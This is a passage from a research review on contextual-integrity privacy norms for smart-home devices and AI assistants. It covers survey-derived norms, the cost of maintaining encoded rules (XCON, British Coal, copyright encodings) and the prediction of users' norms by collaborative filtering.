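Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) applied this method to household devices in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. They drew on research papers and press coverage to choose eight devices as senders, eight recipients, nine types of information and 13 conditions, one of which was no condition. The subject was always the device's owner. In one scenario, a fitness tracker records its owner's exercise routine and sends it to the owner's doctor if the owner has given consent.

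These lists allow 8 × 8 × 9 × 13 = 7,488 combinations. The researchers removed those that did not fit existing products, such as a refrigerator that sends its owner's heart rate, and kept 3,840. Each participant rated about 80 flows, all with the same device and type of information, on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had answers from 1,731 American adults, or about 37 ratings per flow.

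Most flows received negative scores. The conditions with the most notable results were these, where each range covers the average scores for different recipients:

| Condition | Average scores |
|---|---|
| the owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| there is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| the owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| the recipient stores the data indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
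| the recipient uses the data for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

The weather app's request meets both the first and the last of these conditions. Respondents liked flows with consent and disliked flows for advertising, but nobody rated a flow with both, so the survey does not show how they would judge this request. One participant noticed that "consent" can mean ticking a box under an unread privacy policy, and became more doubtful about accepting that kind of consent. Others may have imagined something more deliberate when they rated flows with consent highly.

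The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800, or about 73 cents per flow. The groups that wrote rules for care robots reported no comparable figure. The survey's low cost suggests that collecting answers is cheap once somebody has the right questions, although Serramia and colleagues call domain knowledge difficult to obtain in their position paper. That cost excludes the researchers' own work in choosing the parameters, deciding which combinations made sense and testing the wording.

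### Seventeen norms for voice assistants

Abdi, Zhan and colleagues carried out a new survey in 2021 for *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* because earlier surveys had left out skills, the apps that outside developers write for voice assistants. Amazon's assistant alone had more than 100,000 skills. A survey three years earlier had covered 3,840 flows and included a voice assistant among its devices, but researchers still needed new questions to cover skills such as a weather app. This supports the position paper's argument that a list of contexts for one technology does not carry over to the next.

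Abdi and colleagues chose 15 types of data, including contacts, and wrote eight scenarios for each. As Serramia and colleagues report in the prediction paper, which uses the same data, this came to 55 questions per type and 825 in total. The number 55 breaks down as follows:

| Recipients | Variations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ten kinds of people, such as partners, housemates and neighbours | with and without a stated purpose | 20 |
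| five kinds of organisation | with a purpose, under six conditions | 30 |
| the same five kinds of organisation | with neither purpose nor condition | 5 |

The organisations were the assistant's provider, skills that need the data for their function, skills that do not, advertising agencies and law enforcement. The researchers analysed answers from 1,738 people, about half of whom used a voice assistant. Each person rated 24 randomly selected scenarios.

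The recipient influenced the ratings most, followed by the type of data when the recipient was a person and by the conditions when it was an organisation. Age, education and attitudes to privacy had smaller effects. A statistical model with all these factors correctly classified about 73% of the ratings as acceptable or unacceptable. Abdi and colleagues considered this too inaccurate for deciding whether to allow a particular flow.

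They therefore used association rule mining to search the data for simpler rules. The confidence of a rule such as "contacts → unacceptable" is the share of matching ratings that agree with it. The researchers set the minimum confidence at 66%, comparable to a two-thirds majority, and merged rules that differed only in details. This left 17 norms, 11 for flows to people and six for flows to organisations, all six of which were prohibitions.

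| Flow to an organisation | Share of ratings against it |
|---|---|
| contacts, to any organisation | 72% |
| video call data, to any organisation | 75% |
| banking data, to any organisation | 76% |
| any data, with no stated purpose or condition | 78% |
| any data, to a skill that does not need it | 80% |
| any data, to an advertising agency | 86% |

The paper also gives each rule's lift, which is its confidence divided by the corresponding share among all ratings. For contacts the lift is 1.1, so about 65% of all ratings for organisations must have been negative. People objected to sharing contacts only slightly more than to sharing data with organisations in general.

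Two of these norms forbid the weather app's request, because it involves contacts and a forecast does not need them. They would probably also block storm warnings. The contacts norm makes no exceptions based on purpose, and relevance in the survey depended on a skill's category, so a weather skill would count as irrelevant to contacts whatever it did with them. Condensing 825 questions into 17 norms has the drawback described earlier, that a short rule can cover cases its evidence did not include.

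The condensed norms can also conflict. One permits flows to the user's partner (71% of ratings), and another forbids sharing banking data with anyone in or around the household (87%). If the partner asks the assistant for the user's bank balance, the first norm permits sharing it and the second forbids it. A formal check would find this conflict, and in this case the survey can help resolve it, because participants also rated the specific flow of banking data to a partner. A designer who kept only the 17 norms would lose those ratings.

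### How the number of questions grows

Adding one value to a list adds a scenario for every combination of values from the other lists. In the smart-home survey, a ninth recipient would have added 8 × 9 × 13 = 936 combinations, and a tenth type of information 8 × 8 × 13 = 832. The voice assistant survey grows more slowly because it has only one sender and combines fewer conditions with each recipient.

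| Addition | Smart-home survey (combinations) | Voice assistant survey (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7,488 | 825 |
| one recipient | +936 | +105 for an organisation, +30 for a kind of person |
| one type of information | +832 | +55 |
| one condition | +576 | +75 |
| a second subject | +7,488 | +825 |

Apthorpe and colleagues kept about half of their combinations. If the same share were kept, adding one recipient would give users about 480 more flows to rate, and adding one type of information would give them about 430 more. If the cost rose in proportion, these additions would cost roughly $350 and $310 respectively, which a manufacturer could afford.

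The number of combinations becomes unmanageable when several lists grow together or when their values become more specific. Doubling all four lists in the smart-home survey would multiply the combinations by 16, to 119,808. Allowing two conditions at once, which the weather app's request requires, would raise the number of condition options from 13 to 79 (none, 12 single conditions and 66 pairs) and produce 45,504 combinations. Treating each of 100,000 skills as a separate recipient would add more than 93 million combinations.

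Researchers avoid this by asking about categories of apps. The category "a skill that does not need the data" covers thousands of apps, including ones that do not exist yet, so nobody has to repeat the survey for each new app. Somebody then has to decide which apps need which data, which again requires domain knowledge, and for the weather app that decision is most of the problem. Grouping would be unavoidable for an assistant that picks its own services while working on a task, since its developers could not list the recipients beforehand.

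The subject is the hardest parameter to extend, and both surveys held it constant. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that what a user says to an assistant may concern other people, but they left this out to keep the survey small. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues surveyed 761 people in the United States about smart homes from the perspectives of both owners and bystanders, whose preferences vary and may differ from those of the main user. The friends in the address book are in a similar position to bystanders, because someone else decides whether the assistant shares their details.

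### Majority norms as defaults

Even a perfect survey of opinion would produce norms that some users reject, so the position paper considers such norms suitable only as defaults. Abdi and colleagues similarly propose their norms as default settings that users should be able to change, and suggest that assistants could learn individual preferences over time.

In the prediction paper, Serramia and colleagues compared individual answers from a sample of participants in Abdi and colleagues' survey with the average answer to the same question. Using the average to predict individual answers gave an error of 1.04 points on the five-point scale, and 1.29 points for the 100 participants whose answers varied most. Random guesses had an error of 1.61 points in the main test, so the average is informative, but an error of one point is the difference between "neutral" and "somewhat acceptable". Predictions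 based on similar users' answers were more accurate than the average.

This result is compatible with the finding that personal characteristics mattered less than context, because Abdi and colleagues measured only a few characteristics, such as age, education and general concern about privacy. Two people who match on these characteristics can still disagree about storm warnings, and the statistical model would treat them alike.

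The number of users a norm overrules also depends on the threshold. Of the 17 norms, 12 would remain if the minimum agreement were 75%, and only five if it were 80%. The norm on sharing contacts with organisations and the one that accepts sharing with a partner would both fail at 75%. As with the thresholds in Morales's online community, the data do not determine how large a majority should be able to decide for everyone.

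The norm about partners is the only one of the 17 that allows a flow, and it is probably the most dangerous one to get wrong. Abdi and colleagues note that partners and close relatives sometimes use smart devices to spy on or abuse people. The 29% of ratings against sharing with a partner may include some from people in that situation. A user who disagrees with a default prohibition only has to change a setting or answer a question, so it would be reasonable to require more agreement for a default that releases data than for one that withholds it.

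Dissenting users can change the default, but the position paper notes that many users of social networks never do, and Abdi and colleagues cite research that people are unlikely to configure access controls in their homes. Such users keep the default permanently, so the objection to majority norms is more serious than the word "default" suggests.

The view of most people in one population may also be a minority view in another. Apthorpe and colleagues surveyed only Americans, and their participants were younger and better educated than Americans overall. *Smart Spaces Private Lives*, a study of Saudi households, found that families negotiate privacy collectively, and that family hierarchies and cultural obligations shape the result. A questionnaire that people fill in alone could miss such norms even with Saudi participants, because what one person finds acceptable may differ from what the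 household has agreed.

### Stated answers and actual behaviour

People also do not always act on the preferences they state. The position paper cites a survey in which 81% of users did not feel very secure sharing private information through social networks, and a study in which most users skipped the privacy policy when they signed up for a social network. In Abdi and colleagues' survey, flows to organisations were most acceptable when users could review or delete the data, but the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that users of voice assistants rarely do so. A norm that permits sharing whenever users can delete the data would match the survey answers, but the recipient would usually keep the data.

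One explanation is that respondents give up nothing when they answer a survey. Someone can rate advertising as completely unacceptable without losing a forecast. Apthorpe and colleagues included a price discount among their conditions, and it made a statistically significant difference in fewer than 10% of comparisons. This is a weak test, though, because the discount was imaginary and the product unnamed, and a real discount might have more effect.

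Experience with the devices might also change what people find acceptable. Owners of smart-home devices were slightly more accepting than other people in the first survey, while users of voice assistants were slightly less accepting than non-users in the second. These small differences give little reason to dismiss the answers of people who have never used the product, although neither survey followed the same people before and after they bought a device.

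Behaviour is not clearly better evidence than stated answers. In the weather example, the log shows that the user agreed, so a norm inferred from it would give the app access to the contacts. A survey participant is not waiting for a forecast and can consider the request without that pressure. But a participant who rates 80 similar flows for one dollar may stop paying attention, and in both surveys about 13% of those who finished failed the attention checks.

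Under contextual integrity, neither kind of evidence settles whether a flow is appropriate, because a flow that people have come to accept may still be a bad one. When a new technology changes how information moves, Nissenbaum's theory also requires assessing whether the new flow serves the aims and values of its context. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, observe that quantitative studies mostly identify which flows people find appropriate and rarely use the full theory to evaluate them. For instance, Abdi and colleagues found that participants on average accepted giving law enforcement access to smart camera recordings to investigate a crime. That average can help a company choose a default, but it does not show whether such access is fair to the people police are most likely to investigate.

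## Records of what it takes to maintain encoded rules

Apthorpe and colleagues collected their survey answers cheaply, but those answers reflect the devices and opinions of the time. Serramia and colleagues claim in the position paper that domain knowledge is difficult both to obtain and to maintain. These are separate tasks. To obtain knowledge, people find out what a norm should require and first encode it. To maintain it, they have to notice relevant changes, work out which norms those changes affect, and correct those norms without damaging others.

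Rules can take a lot of work to write and little to maintain, or the reverse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes DENDRAL, the first expert system, which inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. People had to write down the extensive knowledge of chemistry it depended on, which is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck mentioned earlier. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, eased this bottleneck by learning rules from examples. But molecules behave the same way from year to year, so a correct rule about them stays correct.

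Kampik and colleagues describe a contrasting scenario in which software agents schedule COVID-19 vaccinations under eligibility rules that differ between countries and can change whenever a new variant appears. A clinic can easily look up the current policy, but its scheduling program is wrong from the day the policy changes until somebody corrects it.

Norms for software agents can go out of date for at least four reasons. The examples below use the weather app norm, which forbids the app from reading the user's contacts until the user grants access in the settings menu.

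| What changes | Example | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Law | a statute requires separate consent for advertising | a general yes in the settings is no longer enough |
| Product | an update removes the settings menu | the user has no way to lift the ban |
| Users' attitudes | the user moves to a place with frequent floods | the ban now blocks storm warnings that the user wants |
| Agents present | an insurance company's app joins the system | the norm covers weather apps and does not apply to it |

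Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, give similar reasons: members join or leave, their values shift, and technology and regulation change. Their example of an outdated norm is a vaccination requirement that remains in force after the pandemic ends.

### XCON

Some of the clearest figures on maintenance come from XCON, an expert system at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers selected the components of their computers from a wide range, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined incompatible parts. XCON completed each order and determined where the components should go in the cabinets. Its rules encoded facts about one field that other people kept changing, although they were not norms for software agents.

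John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. Polit, a Digital employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who were supposed to maintain it were not experts in AI, and none of them knew the programming language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500.

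*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON reached 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite the system in it.

Maintenance also required trained people. When Digital acquired a second expert system, XSEL, the XCON team had no time to maintain it, so the company had to train others. It then set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, about a year of training for each new maintainer.

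Polit lists knowledge acquisition and maintenance as separate steps and writes that maintenance "probably represents the largest cost". This supports the claim by Serramia and colleagues, but it is one employee's judgement, and he gives no cost figures. He also uses "maintenance" to include extending the system and adding new knowledge, so the term covers work that is also acquisition, such as writing rules for a new Digital component. The figure from Soloway and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it counts changed rules rather than hours of work, and a change might have taken five minutes or a week.

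Maintaining encoded rules can be a good investment even when it is expensive, because the system's savings could pay for a large team. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to save $25 million a year.

Digital also had two advantages that the maker of a voice assistant lacks. The engineers who designed its components worked for the same company as the people who maintained XCON, while outside developers can change a weather app without telling anyone. XCON also used the same set of rules for every order. If each of a million users of an assistant has their own norms, one change to the product could require a million separate corrections, unless the norms share a part that a maintainer can correct once.

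### Injury claims at British Coal

Legal rules change too, and researchers began to encode them at about the same time. In 1986, Sergot and others published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which showed that a computer could execute legislation. Few organisations went on to adopt such systems, although by 1992 developers understood fairly well how to build them. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, consider maintenance the greatest remaining barrier to adoption, because an organisation can't tell whether a system is worth building if an amendment might make it useless the following year.

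They worked with British Coal on a system for handling employees' compensation claims for injuries at work. The clerks who dealt with these claims had to keep up with many changes each year.

| Source of change | Changes per year |
|---|---|
| court judgements in British Coal cases | 10–20 |
| relevant judgements about other employers | 5 |
| new statutory instruments | up to 20 |
| technical instructions | 10 |
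| British Coal's own policy decisions | 10–15 |
| medical opinion, solicitors' practices, working methods | about 30 |

These add up to at most 100 changes a year, or about two a week. The law accounts for only 55 of the 100. The rest include a decision by the company, a new medical view that some substance causes dermatitis, and a firm of solicitors starting to issue writs sooner. A maintainer who followed only new legislation and court cases would miss these other changes.

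The timing of changes matters as well as their number. A payroll program needs new tax rates, but governments announce these well in advance and change them in predictable ways. A judgement or a new medical opinion can arrive at any time, so Bench-Capon and Coenen reject a single yearly update. Voice assistants seem closer to the British Coal case than to payroll, since developers change their apps whenever they choose.

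The record is better evidence of the need for maintenance than of the work involved. Many of the changes were minor, and Bench-Capon and Coenen do not report how long any of them took to encode. Their companion paper, *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992), reports that building the pilot system took three developers six person-months, including the time to learn the tools. Two of the three had never built a legal system before. Without a similar figure for a year of updates, nobody can tell whether they took more work than building the system.

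### Tracing each rule to its source

Bench-Capon and Coenen propose a solution called isomorphism. Each rule in the program must come from one self-contained passage in the source text, though one passage may produce several rules.

They illustrate the reason with an old British pension. Section 39(1) of the Social Security Act gives the pension to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, subject to other conditions. Section 27(1) sets pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert who handles claims might combine the two sections into a shortcut and approve men over 108 and women over 103. The shortcut picks out the right people at first, but somebody has to raise both ages every July.

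A shortcut based on dates of birth, before 5 July 1883 for men and before 5 July 1888 for women, avoids the yearly update but still combines the two sections. If Parliament amended section 27(1), a maintainer could not tell from these dates that they depended on it. With a separate rule for each section, the maintainer would only have to replace the rule about pensionable age.

The norm for the weather app contains a shortcut of the same kind. Its condition, "until the user grants access in the settings menu", combines a fact about the user with a fact about the product. A developer could divide it into two rules:

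- The app must not use the contacts for advertising without the user's deliberate consent.
- On this device, a choice in the settings menu counts as deliberate consent.

If the manufacturer redesigns the menu, only the second rule has to change.

At British Coal, the developers stored links between each passage and the rules based on it. When a passage changed, the software placed a warning triangle next to the affected rules. Bench-Capon and Coenen also planned checks for errors that an update might introduce, including one they call a soft inconsistency. Suppose one rule is "if an app asks for the contacts, the assistant releases them" and another is "if an app asks for the contacts, the assistant does not release them". Read as plain statements, these do not contradict each other, but together they imply that no app ever asks for the contacts. A maintainer who knows that apps do ask can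 see that something is wrong. The checks could not find every such error, and some of the tools were still rough specifications in 1992.

An update can also change a rule's effect without anybody editing the rule. Bench-Capon and Coenen warn that adding a new value to a list may affect rules that express a negation through the list's other values. Suppose an assistant recognises three purposes for using contacts: forecasts, storm warnings and advertising. Its developer encodes "not for advertising" as permission for forecasts and storm warnings. If a later version adds "training a language model" to the list, the rule forbids that too. If the developer had instead permitted every purpose except advertising, the rule would permit the new one. The two versions were equivalent while the list had three entries, so nobody may have noticed that choosing between them would decide whether later purposes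 were permitted.

Bratley and others object that a useful program needs experts' knowledge of how to interpret vague terms as well as the legal texts, and that adding this knowledge would break the correspondence with the text. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that in the fields they have in mind, this knowledge also exists in writing, as guidance for clerks, and developers can encode it separately. The reply works for British Coal but less well for a care robot or a voice assistant, because carers seldom write down norms such as closing the curtains, and no document records what a particular user thinks of storm warnings. A developer could still link each norm to the survey question or user's answer it came from, with a date, so that a maintainer can at least see how old the evidence is.

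Another problem, which Sergot raises, is that repeated amendments can leave legislation so badly organised that a program with the same structure would be badly organised too. Bench-Capon and Coenen answer that Parliament will probably continue to amend the messy text, so a program with a tidier structure would be harder to update. They also recommend following whichever text the users actually work from. Many social security officers, for example, think in terms of their department's manual rather than the Act. A program based on the manual can't be updated after the law changes until the manual is revised, and it may give wrong answers in the meantime.

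These are good arguments, but they are not measurements. Bench-Capon and Coenen acknowledge that one encouraging case is not proof and that their method may require more work at the start. A fair test would compare the work needed to update two systems for the same law, only one of which was isomorphic. In 2009, Bench-Capon and Gordon's *Isomorphism and Argumentation* reconsidered the principles for representing legislation and still gave considerations such as maintenance as a main reason for demanding isomorphism. The method also helps only with small changes. Bench-Capon and Coenen expect developers to rebuild much of the system if a law changes completely.

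### Three encodings of the same law

Maintainers usually change rules that somebody else wrote. This is easier if two people reading the same passage would write similar rules, but legal language often allows more than one reading. Bench-Capon and Coenen illustrate this with an abstract provision that covers only people who are "Q or R and S". Someone who is Q but not S qualifies if the provision means "Q, or both R and S", but not if it means "either Q or R, and also S".

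In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested how similar such encodings are. Three research assistants with legal training separately translated sections of the Australian Copyright Act into a programming language based on deontic logic. They had up to 7.5 hours in each of two weeks. In the first week, they encoded four exceptions that allow people to use protected works for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. In the second, they encoded three sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it, but first spent two hours agreeing on the key terms.

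The researchers counted the terms and rules that each pair of participants shared and divided the count by the pair's average total. They repeated the comparison after tidying the code, for example by standardising tenses and removing words such as "the".

| Average similarity | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
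| rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Even after the meeting and the tidying, about 61% of the rules did not match. Rules could differ even where participants agreed about the law. One participant represented "research or study" as a single term, while another used eight terms to distinguish, for instance, work by a lecturer from work by a teacher. A participant could also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. Two programs can therefore reach the same verdict in every case without sharing a rule. Witt and colleagues did not compare verdicts, so the experiment does not show how often the participants disagreed about the law.

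The differences in the code still matter for maintenance. If an amendment removed teachers from the exception, a maintainer could delete the relevant terms from the detailed version but would first have to split up the single term in the other version. The meeting about terms took little effort and seems to have helped, although the participants encoded different sections in the two weeks, which may explain some of the improvement. The three participants had also worked together before and followed the same conventions, so the encodings of people who hadn't might differ more.

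Similar code can also be wrong, because several people can make the same mistake. Witt and colleagues mention Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically compared data to identify people who had received too much welfare. Its developers had inadvertently encoded legal errors. The government demanded repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

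### Changes to AI products in 2025 and 2026

Voice assistants and other AI products have continued to change since the surveys of their users. In March 2025, Amazon told some owners of its Echo speakers that it would remove the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting on 28 March. On a few models, this setting had let the device turn speech into text itself instead of sending the audio to Amazon. The company said its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. Users could still ask Amazon not to keep their recordings.

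Suppose a user's norm was "the assistant must not send my voice recordings to the manufacturer". Before the change, an Echo with this setting could comply and still answer questions. Afterwards, it could comply only by not answering spoken requests. The remaining option, that Amazon deletes the audio after processing it, corresponds to a different norm, which limits how long the company stores recordings rather than whether it receives them. The user's preference may not have changed, so a new survey of attitudes would not have revealed the problem, and somebody had to know what the update did.

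The tools available to AI agents have also multiplied. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to outside services, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. A service that uses the protocol gives the application a list of tools, such as "search the calendar", and can notify it when the list changes. If a calendar service adds a tool that exports the contact details of everyone invited to a meeting, an assistant may be able to use it the same day. A list of norms written the week before has no entry for the tool, so the system's default applies. If the default permits whatever no norm prohibits, the assistant can export the contacts before anyone has considered whether it should.

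New types of data can cause the same problem. In January 2026, OpenAI added a health section to ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. HIPAA, the American health privacy law that Barth and colleagues partly expressed in logic, mainly regulates health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally does not cover apps that patients choose to give their records to. Even a perfect encoding of HIPAA would therefore lack norms for what the AI company may do with those records.

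### What nobody has measured

These cases show that product changes can leave norms meaningless or incomplete, but not how much work it takes to correct them. After Amazon's change, one engineer might have found and rewritten the affected norm in an hour, or a company might have had to ask thousands of users which of the remaining options they preferred. No published study seems to have measured the work needed to keep an AI assistant's norms correct over time, so the claim that this is difficult rests on analogies with older systems and on individual cases.

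According to Ajmeri and colleagues, existing metrics for norms cover how often agents comply and what enforcement costs. These metrics don't show whether a norm is out of date, since agents may comply with an obsolete norm only to avoid a sanction. A single violation may be noise, but a pattern of violations and complaints suggests that the norm no longer fits. Ajmeri and colleagues propose indices to track the gap between norms and people's values, but this is a research plan, and they report no results.

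The analogies are also limited because XCON and British Coal are known partly because their maintenance was a problem, and other fields are more stable. Bench-Capon and Coenen expect a system that diagnoses faults in a machine to need little maintenance until the machine becomes obsolete. An assistant that gains new tools every month probably resembles XCON more than a diagnostic system, but nobody has shown that half of its norms would change in a year.

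Automation could reduce the work of maintaining norms. Some of the programs described earlier revise norms by themselves, and Serramia and colleagues suggest predicting a user's norms again from newer data to see whether they still hold. They also suggest that when a new norm contradicts an old one, the system could abolish the old one. This policy is easy to apply but risky, because if the system treats a hurried yes to the weather app as a new norm, it would replace a prohibition the user had thought about carefully.

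### Norms that outlast the product

People who want to write norms by hand can reply that most of this work is avoidable. A norm that names a menu, an app or a tool goes out of date when that item changes, but a general norm may not. "Do not use my contacts for advertising without my deliberate consent" would still apply after every product change described above. The norm against sending any data to advertising agencies, which Abdi and colleagues derived from their survey in 2021, would also still apply.

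The reply is good, and developers can apply it through isomorphism by keeping the general norm separate from the definitions that connect it to a product, as with the two rules for the weather app. If 40 norms mention deliberate consent and the settings menu disappears, a maintainer then has to rewrite one definition instead of 40 norms. Stable norms also help the other agents in the system. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that agents may fail to coordinate if norms change too quickly.

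But someone still has to maintain the definitions and decide whether each new tool uses contacts for advertising, which the tool's description may not make clear. A mistake in a shared definition also affects every norm that uses it. If a manufacturer releases a speaker without a screen and redefines deliberate consent as a spoken yes, all 40 norms become weaker, and the hurried user in the weather example now counts as having consented to everything the app asked for.

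## Experiments that predict a user's norms from other users

An assistant could avoid some of the work of writing and updating norms by predicting them from other users' preferences. Zhan and others built a model for this in 2022, using survey answers from Abdi and colleagues. As Zhan, Sarkadi and Such (2023) explain in *Privacy-Enhanced AI Assistants Based on Dialogues and Case Similarity*, the model mines the answers for general rules that fit most users, then combines these rules with feedback from the individual user. Serramia and colleagues report in the position paper that the model predicts norms with 70–80% accuracy.

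The model identifies each data flow by its context, such as the recipient and the type of data, so somebody has to list the possible contexts and how they relate to each other before the model can predict anything. When Zhan and colleagues retested the 2022 model, it also got only 74% of decisions right.

### Filling the gaps in a profile

In the prediction paper, Serramia and colleagues represent a user's preferences without a model of contexts. They label the things a device might do *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and represent the user's attitude to each as a number between −1 (total disapproval) and 1 (total approval). The list of these numbers is the user's preference profile. The device knows only some of these numbers, so its copy of the profile marks the rest with ○.

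A program first has to fill the gaps in a profile to match the user's real one as closely as possible, and then convert the numbers into norms. It can fill a gap by asking the user, but the answer may be wrong. Suppose a user objects to all three items on a list, so the real profile is (−1, −1, −1), and the device already has the first two numbers. If it asks about the third item and the user says yes in a hurry, the completed profile is (−1, −1, 1), with the largest possible error in the third number.

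Serramia and colleagues instead predict the missing number by collaborative filtering, the technique that online stores use to recommend products. To predict what user *u* thinks of item *x*, the program takes four steps:

1. It considers every user *v* who has rated *x*, and finds the items that both *u* and *v* have rated.
2. It adds up the differences between their ratings of those items: sep(*u*, *v*) = Σ |*p*ᵤ(*xᵢ*) − *p*ᵥ(*xᵢ*)|.
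3. It selects all users whose separation from *u* is at most ε. If there are fewer than a minimum number ν, it adds the next closest users until it has enough.
4. It averages the selected users' ratings of *x*.

None of these steps depends on what the items mean. Swapping the labels "share contacts" and "share music" throughout the data would not change the calculation.

A drawback of the separation formula is that it adds up differences without accounting for how many ratings two users share. If two users share five ratings and differ by 0.5 on each, their separation is 2.5. If another two share 50 ratings, agree on 44 and differ by 0.5 on the other six, their separation is 3, even though they are much more alike. Dividing by the number of shared ratings would correct this. Another option, suggested in the position paper, is to count every unknown rating as the maximum difference, so that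 users with little in common end up far apart. In their experiments, Serramia and colleagues ignored anybody who shared fewer than five ratings with the user, which removes the worst cases.

### An example with three users

An example adapted from the prediction paper has three items: sharing data with the assistant's manufacturer (*x*₁), with the internet provider (*x*₂) and with outside app developers (*x*₃).

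| User | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | −1 | −1 | ○ |
| *u*₂ | −1 | ○ | −1 |
| *u*₃ | 1 | ○ | 1 |

An outside developer makes the weather app, so *u*₁'s assistant needs a value for *x*₃. The only item that *u*₁ has in common with either of the other users is *x*₁. The separation between *u*₁ and *u*₂ is |−1 − (−1)| = 0, and between *u*₁ and *u*₃ it is |−1 − 1| = 2. If the program uses only the nearest user, it predicts −1 and prohibits sharing. If it has to use at least two, it averages −1 and 1, predicts 0 and creates no norm. Whether *u*₁ gets any protection therefore depends on the choice of ν, which isn't based on any information about *u*₁.

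The same data can also produce a norm for a bad reason. *u*₃'s assistant needs a value for *x*₂, which only *u*₁ has rated. The program requires at least one neighbour, so it copies *u*₁'s rating of −1 and prohibits sharing with the internet provider, although *u*₁ and *u*₃ completely disagree on the only item they have both rated. In the paper's version of the example, *u*₃ does object to this sharing, so the prediction happens to be right.

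### From predictions to norms

The simplest way to turn a prediction into a norm is to fix two thresholds, for instance −0.25 and 0.25. The program prohibits everything at or below the first and permits everything at or above the second. It creates no norm for values in between, so the assistant has to use another method for those, such as asking the user. The position paper turns strong approval into an obligation, whereas the prediction paper turns it into a permission, which is safer when the approval is only predicted.

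Fixed thresholds treat a guess and a well-supported prediction alike, so Serramia and colleagues also define a measure of confidence:

confidence = 1 − ρ*d* − μ*s*

*d* is the average separation between the user and the selected neighbours, and *s* is the standard deviation of the neighbours' ratings, which measures how much they disagree. The formula caps both at 1, and the weights ρ and μ add up to 1. When confidence is lower, the thresholds move towards the ends of the scale, so the program creates a norm only if the prediction is more extreme.

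| Confidence | Prohibit at or below | Permit at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

These thresholds make permissions easier to create than prohibitions. On a five-point scale, "somewhat acceptable" corresponds to 0.5 and "somewhat unacceptable" to −0.5. A prediction of 0.5 leads to a permission once confidence reaches 0.75, but a prediction of −0.5 never leads to a prohibition. If the program predicts that a user somewhat objects to giving the weather app their contacts, it still asks the user, who may say yes in a hurry. Serramia and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry. A developer who cares more about leaks than about interruptions could swap the two formulas.

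The measure also does not prevent the poorly founded norm for *u*₃. Here *d* is 1 because the separation of 2 exceeds the cap, and *s* is 0 because there can be no disagreement with only one neighbour. With equal weights, confidence is therefore 0.5, and a prediction of −1 still leads to a prohibition.

### How accurate the predictions were

Serramia and colleagues tested the method on the answers from the voice assistant survey. Each participant had answered only about 170 of the 825 questions. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers, or about 35, from each of 347 test participants. The other 1,390 served as possible neighbours. To make the task harder, the researchers compared participants on only 40% of their answers, an average of 71 each. They set ε to 0 and ν to 5, so the program used everybody who agreed exactly with the test participant on their shared questions, or the five closest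 people if fewer than five people did.

They then repeated the test without participants who gave similar answers to everything, since such people are easy to predict, and again with only the 100 people whose answers varied most. The table gives the average distance between predicted and real answers, in points on the five-point scale.

| Test participants | Similar users | Average of all participants | Random guesses |
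|---|---|---|---|
| random selection | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| without those who answered uniformly | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| the 100 with the most varied answers | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.88 |

Predicting from similar users' answers reduced the error by about 43% compared with predicting from the average opinion. Most predictions in the first test were within a quarter of a point of the real answer, though a few were off by several points. The method could also identify people who disagree with the majority. On average, participants disliked letting the assistant's provider have their video call data even if they could delete it later, but the method correctly predicted approval for many of those who accepted it. These results are good evidence for the position paper's main idea, that people who agree on some privacy questions tend to agree on others.

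The test was easier than the situation an assistant will often face. Each participant answered about seven questions for each of 24 scenarios, so when the researchers hid one answer, the remaining answers usually included some about the same type of data and similar recipients. An assistant that receives its first request for a user's contacts may have no answers about contacts.

The paper also reports the size of the errors but not how many norms would have been wrong. An average error of 0.6 points on the survey's scale equals 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1. For a user who is exactly neutral, an error of that size is enough to cross a threshold of 0.25 and create a norm the user never wanted.

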